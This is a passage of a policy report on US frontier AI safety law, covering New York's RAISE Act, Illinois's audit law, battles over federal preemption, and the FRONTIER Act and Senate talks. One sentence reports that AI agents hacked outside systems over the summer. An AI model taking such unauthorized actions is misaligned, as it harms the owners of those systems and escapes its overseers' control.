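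In December Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with the text of SB 53, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). One person who had seen her changes guessed that the super PAC had scared her. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions. Bores had also held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul, so her campaign had reason to listen to both sides.

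Hochul may simply have wanted New York's rules to match California's. Tech:NYC (2025), the local industry group, praised that match when she signed the bill. But Lapowsky's sources said her proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's.

At first neither Hochul nor legislative leaders would compromise, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). The legislators then accepted Hochul's text as the starting point and negotiated some of their own provisions back in. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the new year. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced the June text with one that takes effect on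 January 1, 2027.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law | Final law compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report | Same |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same |
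| Incidents to report | Events that show an increased risk, such as theft of a model's weights | Mostly events that have already hurt someone | Same |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Faster, since California normally allows 15 days |
| Safety plan | Must describe testing in detail | Must describe in detail how the developer handles each subject | Slightly stronger wording |
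| Risks from internal use | Release ban also covers internal use | Confidential summaries go to the state | Same |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Higher for repeat violations |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's emergency services division | Attorney general and a new office that can write rules | Stronger |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | Weaker |

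The 72-hour deadline was one of the legislators' clearest wins, but it now applies to fewer events. As in California, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt. The June text would have required a report if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm.

The final law also changed who is covered. Most of it does not apply to a startup that has spent $300 million on training but has few customers, though the June text would have covered that startup. The June text also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Legislators wanted that clause to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, but the final law omits it.

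New York's new oversight office could matter more than the deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places the office in the Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay its costs. That gives New York funding for expert staff, which SB 53 did not provide in California. The office can also write regulations and consider new reporting requirements without new legislation.

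Every two years, large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts with the office. This is registration rather than licensing, because the law does not let the office reject a developer on safety grounds.

Bores said the outcome proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country. That claim was defensible on oversight and deadlines but not on employee protection. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's first proposal and vetoing the bill, since California already imposed the same duties on the same companies. The final law is clearly better than that proposal. Route Fifty credits legislative leaders with the improvements, and it is unclear how much the advocates helped.

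### What Illinois requires

SB 315 was a compromise. Representative Daniel Didech had introduced a broader bill, HB 4705, which combined audits and whistleblower protection with child-safety plans for chatbots. Anthropic supported HB 4705. Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version of that bill before switching to SB 315, which came out of negotiations among the main interested parties, according to Capitol News Illinois.

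Legislators announced SB 315 on May 13, 2026, and by the end of the month it had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. He said Congress and the president had failed to pass similar legislation because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

Most of SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws. The main exception is its audit requirement, according to DLA Piper (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue and models above the usual computing threshold must hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

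The auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This is an improvement on self-reporting, but a limited one. Suppose a framework promises that staff will test every new model for its ability to plan a cyberattack. An auditor can confirm that staff ran the tests, but the company could still pass with tests too weak to detect a dangerous model.

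Developers must share the audit findings, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). Legislators amended the bill to specify who qualifies as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Because of that protection, outsiders probably won't see everything the auditor finds.

A bad audit could lead to a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. As in California, the fines are small for companies this size, and a bad audit would not by itself stop a company from releasing a model. But it would make a violation much easier to prove. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework in California, it had to rely on what the company had published. In Illinois, the attorney general could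 use the findings of an auditor who had examined the company's practices.

The law also bars local governments in Illinois from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Many state legislators do not want Congress to impose a similar bar on states.

### Who lobbied on SB 315

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout its passage, according to Capitol News Illinois, but the NYU Stern Center reports that the rest of the tech lobby fiercely opposed it. Trade groups warned about liability, audit standards and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Capitol News Illinois reports that industry lobbyists had also urged legislators to keep the bill close to California's and New York's laws so that the three would form a "de facto" national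 standard.

Encode lobbied for the audits after losing them in California. The evidence that the Secure AI Project affected the wording is stronger. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* names it, along with Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency, among those whose concerns led to the amendments on auditors and proprietary information. But the report does not say who asked for which change, and Anthropic may have wanted the same changes as the Secure AI Project.

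The two companies' support probably mattered more than any advocacy group's. It let legislators vote for audits without appearing hostile to the industry, and it made the trade groups' warnings less convincing. Safety groups can still claim some credit for keeping the idea of audits alive after both California and New York had dropped it.

### Does each state raise the standard for the next?

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener says New York built on SB 53 and Illinois then went further by requiring audits. The claim about Illinois is right. SB 315 adopted New York's 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations, and system of disclosure statements and fees. It also restored the whistleblower protection that New York had dropped. Illinois legislators plainly started from the other two laws and chose the stricter version of several provisions.

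The claim about New York is true only of the final text. The legislature passed the RAISE Act more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and that version was much stricter. SB 53 then gave Hochul a finished, milder law to replace it with. Without SB 53 she might have vetoed the RAISE Act, so it may have helped New York get a law at all. But it also made that law weaker, and legislators recovered only part of the difference. A modest first law can therefore weaken later ones if a governor treats it as the most a state should do.

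The standard has not risen outside these three states. Illinois was still only the third state with a frontier safety law in July 2026, so the bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee had not produced comparable laws. The bills would have required little more than that companies publish safety plans or face penalties. Such mild bills should have had a good chance if victories in some states made the next ones easier. But the Trump administration opposed state AI regulation, and Republicans controlled Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee, while Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in the three states that passed laws.

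The common objection that the state laws passed only because they match what companies already do is largely right. New York's legislators wrote into the final law that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic said SB 315 formalizes several measures that leading labs already follow, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. The ban on releasing dangerous models, which would have constrained companies most, has failed in both California and New York. But bills requiring existing practice still failed in the Republican states, so party politics must also be part of the explanation.

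The Illinois audits are the best counterexample, because no state had required them before and much of the industry objected. They show that a legislature will sometimes go beyond existing rules when at least two leading developers support the change. It is much less clear that a legislature would do so if every leading developer opposed it.

In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI treats disclosure, incident reporting and audits as the essential elements of a national standard, and warns that adding to them risks "policy creep". A state that wants to go further than Illinois should therefore expect OpenAI to oppose it rather than offer the same help.

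## Stopping Congress from barring state AI laws

In the United States, the main binding safety rules for frontier developers are the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Congress could override all three with a single provision. Republican leaders tried to bar state AI laws twice in 2025. President Trump then tried to achieve part of this by executive order, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to try again. Safety groups opposed preemption throughout, but they were a small part of the opposition.

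Congress often sets a national standard that states must follow, but the first proposal contained none, which alarmed safety groups. If Congress had passed the proposed ten-year moratorium in July 2025, California could still have enacted SB 53 that September, but the state's attorney general could not have enforced it until 2035. Developers could have abandoned their safety frameworks in the meantime without penalty.

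The groups had the easier task, because a bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the White House, and opponents can stop it at any of the three. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. Supporters of preemption tried to get around these obstacles by attaching it to bills that Congress was very likely to pass.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 14, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium as part of Trump's budget bill. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the moratorium covered all state laws regulating AI or automated decision-making, with a few exemptions. The National Conference of State Legislatures objected that this would nullify existing laws as well as new ones. Legislators in at least 45 states had introduced about 550 AI bills that year (Mass Insider, 2025). *Opposition to Federal Preemption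 of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter from civil rights and consumer groups, stressed AI's role in hiring, housing and policing.

Encode and three youth and child-safety groups, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance, led a letter from 77 organizations on May 21. The passages that Common Sense Media (2025) released are mostly about children, for example the danger of sexualized AI companions, but they also mention protection for whistleblowers. The letter came too late to affect the House, which passed the budget bill the next morning by 215 votes to 214.

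Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. The Byrd Rule lets senators remove provisions that have little to do with the budget from a reconciliation bill. Ted Cruz got around the rule by making the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding, and the Senate parliamentarian allowed it, according to Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision*. A state could then have kept its AI laws by giving up the money, and California could have afforded that more easily than a poor rural state.

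In early June, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and an independent) signed a letter asking Congress to drop the moratorium. The organizers included ARI, Encode, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The even party split was probably the letter's main value, since Republican senators could not easily dismiss it as a complaint from Democratic states.

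ARI then concentrated on Republicans. *GOP State Leaders Urge Congress Not to Pass AI Law Moratorium* (MacKenzie, 2025) announced a June 26 press conference moderated by ARI's Satya Thallam. Eight Republican state legislators attended, including Utah's Doug Fiefia, who later introduced a frontier AI bill. ARI's *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium* also mentions 25,000 voter petitions, which is only about 250 per senator and too few to worry most offices.

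Just before the vote, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had criticized the moratorium, agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. On July 1 the Senate removed it, 99 to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

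### Who defeated the moratorium

Safety groups have a stronger claim to credit here than if an ordinary bill had died in committee, because the moratorium was removed from a bill that became law. It is much harder to show that they changed the decisive votes. Blackburn said the provision would let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. Encode had made the argument about children, but so had many child-safety groups, and Tennessee's music industry had its own reasons to worry about voice cloning. Catastrophic risk played almost no visible part in her decision.

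Republican officeholders probably mattered most. The party could lose only three votes in the Senate, and the budget bill passed that day on the vice president's tiebreaking vote, so leaders risked defeat if they insisted on a clause that several of their own senators disliked. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked them to remove it. Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, noted in a later letter that forty state attorneys general had also opposed the moratorium. Attorneys general enforce state laws, so they stood to lose power directly.

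ARI and Encode contributed mainly by organizing. They helped find Republican state legislators who would object publicly and kept groups with very different concerns working toward the same vote. The moratorium might well have failed even without them, given opposition from governors and Blackburn. But leaders could spare only three votes, so even modest extra pressure could have mattered.

### The defense bill

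In November 2025, Republicans were again seeking support for preemption, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put preemption in the NDAA, and Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

ARI publicized a second letter from state lawmakers the following week. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* puts the number of signers at over 290, but the party breakdown adds up to 280: 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and an independent. Republicans made up 37% of the signers, down from half on the first letter. Trump's statement may have discouraged Republicans from signing, although the organizers also had less time to recruit them.

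The announcement also promoted NoAILawBan.org, a live tracker of lawmakers and public figures who had spoken against preemption. A tracker costs little to run and can show a hesitant Republican that others in the party have already objected. There is no public evidence that it changed anyone's position.

Matsui cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans and independents, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The poll is good evidence that people want rules, but it is weak evidence against preemption because people who want rules may prefer that Congress write them.

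In early December Scalise conceded that the NDAA was not the right place for the measure, and the final bill left it out. No member of Congress had to vote on it, so it is harder to tell who stopped it than it was in July. The defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democratic opposition may have been enough to block the measure. Some prominent Republicans also objected, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. ARI and its allies helped make the proposal politically risky to support, but they probably deserve less of the credit than they did for the July vote.

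### The executive order and its lawsuits

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to list such laws.

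An executive order cannot override state law on its own. The administration would have to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an article by the law firm Manatt, calls the available theories "fragile or untested in application." According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department identifies a law and refers it to the task force before the Justice Department acts.

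The Justice Department set up the task force on January 9, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Commerce had still not published its list by late June, according to WLF (2026), a commentary from the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation. The Justice Department joined its first case without waiting for the list.

That case concerned a Colorado law on discrimination by software used for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, and the Justice Department (2026) intervened on April 24, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. This was apparently the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

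Colorado agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. WLF counts this as the task force's first win, but the court never decided whether the law was constitutional. The task force's role is also uncertain. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department's announcement did not mention it. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement for the law on May 14.

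In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images. In its brief, the department cited the executive order and warned of harm to national security, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A judge denied xAI's request to block the law, which took effect on August 1.

Neither case involved a frontier safety law, and there is no public sign that the task force had challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. Some Republicans wanted it to. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Rep. Gabe Evans and his allies called New York a "de facto national regulator" and complained about the RAISE Act's mandatory annual audits, which New York's legislators had removed before passing the bill.

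Manatt lists SB 53 as a possible target for a First Amendment challenge, on the theory that a state may not control what AI models express. That theory fits SB 53 poorly because the law does not regulate a model's answers. The government could instead object to California forcing companies to publish safety plans, but courts often allow states to require factual disclosures. Another possible argument is that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* promotes this argument but acknowledges that the Supreme Court recently narrowed the doctrine.

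The department may also struggle to find a company to sue alongside it. In Colorado it relied on xAI, and WLF expects the department to have more trouble with cases it brings alone. Anthropic supported both SB 53 and SB 315, and OpenAI supported SB 315, so neither is likely to sue.

The order therefore did not stop the states most determined to regulate frontier AI. Illinois enacted its audit requirement seven months later. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Threats may have worked better elsewhere, since Colorado weakened its law without waiting for a ruling and Republican states have not passed frontier bills.

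Safety groups also have less to do in a lawsuit than in a vote in Congress, because state attorneys general have to defend the laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has been the most persistent public critic of the administration's legal claims. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 that its rules could preempt laws like Colorado's, the center replied that the commission had no such authority.

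### The White House framework and the limits of the letters

On March 3, 2026, 51 Republican state legislators sent Trump a letter urging him to let states lead on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized the letter in *50 GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead*. On March 20, the White House nonetheless published a legislative framework that asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens".

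The framework was a more serious political threat than the moratorium because it would let states keep their laws against fraud and harm to children. That could split the coalition Encode had helped build, since state lawmakers had objected to preemption mostly over deepfakes, scams and dangers to young people.

Safety groups had to defend frontier laws more directly in June, when a draft of the Great American AI Act proposed to bar states from regulating AI development for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) worked with a Democratic state senator from Massachusetts and a Republican from Ohio on a letter from 203 legislators opposing the ban, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). ARI's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* says that ARI, Encode and others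 also gathered thousands of petitions in Massachusetts, the home state of the draft's Democratic coauthor, Lori Trahan.

| Letter from state lawmakers | Signers | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 260, half of them Republicans | Ten-year moratorium | The Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | 280, 37% Republicans | Preemption in the defense bill | Negotiators left it out |
| March 2026 | 51, all Republicans | Preemption by the White House | The framework asked for it anyway |
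| June 2026 | 203, from both parties | Three-year ban in a draft bill | Not enacted by early December |

By November 19 Trahan was calling for a federal floor, which would let stronger state laws stand. The petitions were well targeted and may have influenced her. But Democrats had just won the House, so she also had much less reason to concede anything on preemption.

### The case for one national rule

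More than 40 free-market groups and trade associations supported preemption in a letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (Gardner, Chilson, Siefring et al., 2026). They asked for a temporary ban on certain state AI laws while Congress wrote a national framework, and noted that existing laws and federal agencies would remain in place.

The letter argues that AI crosses state borders, so a few large states can end up setting rules for everyone. This is a good argument about democracy, because if a company changes a model to satisfy California, people in Ohio get the changed model too, and they cannot vote out California's legislators. The letter also argues that conflicting rules raise prices and hurt startups most, because startups, unlike large companies, cannot afford lawyers.

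The argument about startups is much weaker against the three frontier laws, which mostly exempt small developers, than against a law like Colorado's, which affected many ordinary businesses. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in July 2025 that state frontier bills could either create the feared patchwork or converge and prepare the way for a common standard. So far they have mostly converged, with three very similar laws. States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, according to S&P Global, but only two were frontier safety laws.

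Some conservatives reject the patchwork argument more broadly. Hayden (2026) argues in *Patchwork or Consensus*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, that state policies show what Americans want from AI regulation.

Opponents also doubt that a temporary ban would lead to a national framework. A developer that faces several state laws has a reason to support a federal law that replaces them. If Congress suspends the state laws first, the developer loses that reason and may prefer no federal law. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance made this point in 2025, saying the moratorium would give large technology companies "all the leverage to stop federal legislation".

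Few of these opponents object to federal rules as such. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They and the safety groups could accept a federal minimum standard, but states could still go further, so companies would not get the single rule they want. A federal law that replaced state rules but required strong audits might protect the public better than the three existing laws do. Whether safety groups should accept preemption therefore depends on how strong a federal standard Congress offers in exchange.

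## Federal frontier AI bills and what became of them

Congress had not passed a comprehensive frontier AI law by early December 2026. Members wrote more serious bills that year than before, and the main ones would have set federal safety rules in exchange for overriding some state laws. Safety groups probably helped improve the terms, but their responses to the offers differed.

### The early bills

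In 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework in which they proposed an independent body to license developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The framework had still not become a bill by May 2025.

Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, led a bipartisan group that focused more narrowly on AI that could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or launch a major cyberattack. Their bill, introduced in December 2024, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models. It had almost no time to advance because that Congress ended and Romney retired a few weeks later.

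Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the AI Risk Evaluation Act, according to PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025). The Energy Department would run a testing program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and nobody could deploy such a model unless its developer took part. Violations would cost $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill is weaker than licensing because it requires testing but sets no score that a model must reach. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

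### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of an AI bill for comment before formal introduction. Two more members from each party joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's main terms.

The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that several of the draft's disclosure duties closely resembled those in the state laws.

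The draft would require large developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, the government's AI testing center. The auditor would check twice a year whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Illinois requires auditors to check only whether the developer is following its framework.

The draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, more than six times its 2026 budget. But CAISI's standards would have been voluntary, and its powers would have ended after three years.

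In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The bill did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the bill's language could override all three.

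The line between development and deployment is hard to draw. If a state forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the law regulates development and is therefore preempted. A court might well disagree, but Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, warned Senate Majority Leader John Thune that years of litigation would deter state attorneys general from bringing cases.

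ARI criticized the draft most strongly. Days before the release, the group began running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. ARI's president, Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it did too little to justify overriding the states. NetChoice, a technology trade group, broadly supported the draft but called its auditing rules "aggressive".

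The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, took a middle position. It considered the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) says the draft "represents the best chance yet for significant federal action", but groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats were split between compromising with Republicans and pursuing much broader rules, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft.

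### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. They reworked the parts on frontier developers and left out much of the rest.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
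| Federal standards | Voluntary | Binding minimum requirements for frameworks |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers, twice a year | A yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment by licensed verifiers for the very largest developers |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State rules it would override | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | Duties on catastrophic risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |

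The spending test would cover well-funded developers that do not yet have many customers, which the state laws mostly exempt. The definition of an incident is also broader. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which California and New York do not require. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve any harm.

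The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to have a licensed verifier judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines "acceptable" as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of helping to cause $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Many people would consider that risk outrageous.

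The bill does give verifiers a good reason to be strict. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The Commerce secretary could also halt a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order another 90. The secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. A developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. ARI's August blueprint would let officials act alone for only 72 hours, so on this point the bill gives the government more power than ARI asked for.

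The order would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds, which would limit the White House. In June, without such rules, the administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

One of the bill's weaknesses is that the Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the department could not extend the rules to them.

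The bill also gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If state laws stopped applying immediately, the companies could spend that year under neither set of rules. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

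The scope of preemption is unclear. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations", which could suggest that existing laws survive, yet the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The ban is much narrower than the one in June, but it may be permanent, since the summary mentions no expiry date.

### How much credit the critics deserve

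The revision is some of the best evidence that lobbying has changed a federal AI bill. Critics asked for narrower preemption in June, and the July text narrowed it. Trahan's office said it had made the change during seven weeks of feedback, but did not say whose feedback led to it. Unions, civil rights groups and other Democrats had also objected. The 72-hour deadline may have come from New York's law rather than from a lobbyist.

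Safety groups and researchers welcomed the FRONTIER Act. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, Nathan Calvin of Encode calls the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI calls it the strongest federal frontier bill to date. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Trahan's office chose these quotations, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. Several of the people quoted, including Calvin and Bullock, also wanted further changes. The office did not quote ARI.

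House leaders referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and then to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

### The Senate talks

Senate negotiators instead pursued a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar led the talks, and Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also had input. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

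The pressure to act was unusually strong. AI agents had hacked outside systems over the summer, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and publicly warned that people building AI thought it might kill everyone by 2030. On September 14, AI stocks fell worldwide after the heads of several leading companies called for slower development.

*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes the terms under discussion. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as AI-aided nuclear or biological weapons.

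*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) adds that the Commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products.

A duty of care adapts easily to new technology because legislators don't have to list every precaution in advance, but nobody knows exactly what the law requires until an agency or a court decides. Reuters could not establish what the senators meant by "reasonable", and the senators were still negotiating how much power the government would have.

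They disagreed over how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). In their public statements, Cruz spoke of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cantwell wanted national laboratories to test the most powerful models and check whether they could help with cyberattacks as well as weapons. None of the three statements mentions losing control of AI, the danger that worries many safety groups most. But the statements were short, and the private drafts may have covered more.

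Trump said on September 14 that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he would not sign a bill. Congress also had little time before the November 3 elections, with the House planning to meet for only one week and the Senate for about three.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably afterwards too (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). He planned to seek unanimous consent for a much smaller bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control.

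### What the safety groups asked for

Twenty organizations wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, on September 16 with a list of minimum demands. The letter, published by ARI (2026), was signed by most of the American safety groups that lobby on frontier AI, including Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. The five individual signers included Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt.

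The groups made three demands:

- The government, rather than the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent audits of AI models should be mandatory.
- Federal law should be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules.

The letter calls advanced AI a "plausibly existential" risk, language that ARI and its partners had avoided in their 2024 letters on the AI Safety Institute. It treats whistleblower protection and rules for children's chatbots as important but not essential to a frontier framework. None of the main proposals then under discussion met all three demands. The table also includes the voluntary agreement that the White House reached two weeks later.

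| Proposal | Binding standards set by government | Mandatory independent audits | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | No. CAISI would write "voluntary standards" | Yes. Licensed verifiers would report twice a year | No. It would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Partly. Regulators would set "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" | Yes. Large developers must "retain a third party to perform an independent audit" | No. It would bar "new substantive obligations" on the same subjects |
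| Senate talks, September | Partly. Developers would have a duty of care, with "reasonable" still undefined | Partly. The government could send its own auditors | No. It would block state laws on certain risks |
| White House Accord, September 29 | No. It is voluntary | No. Companies agreed to hire auditors without a legal duty | It leaves state laws in force |

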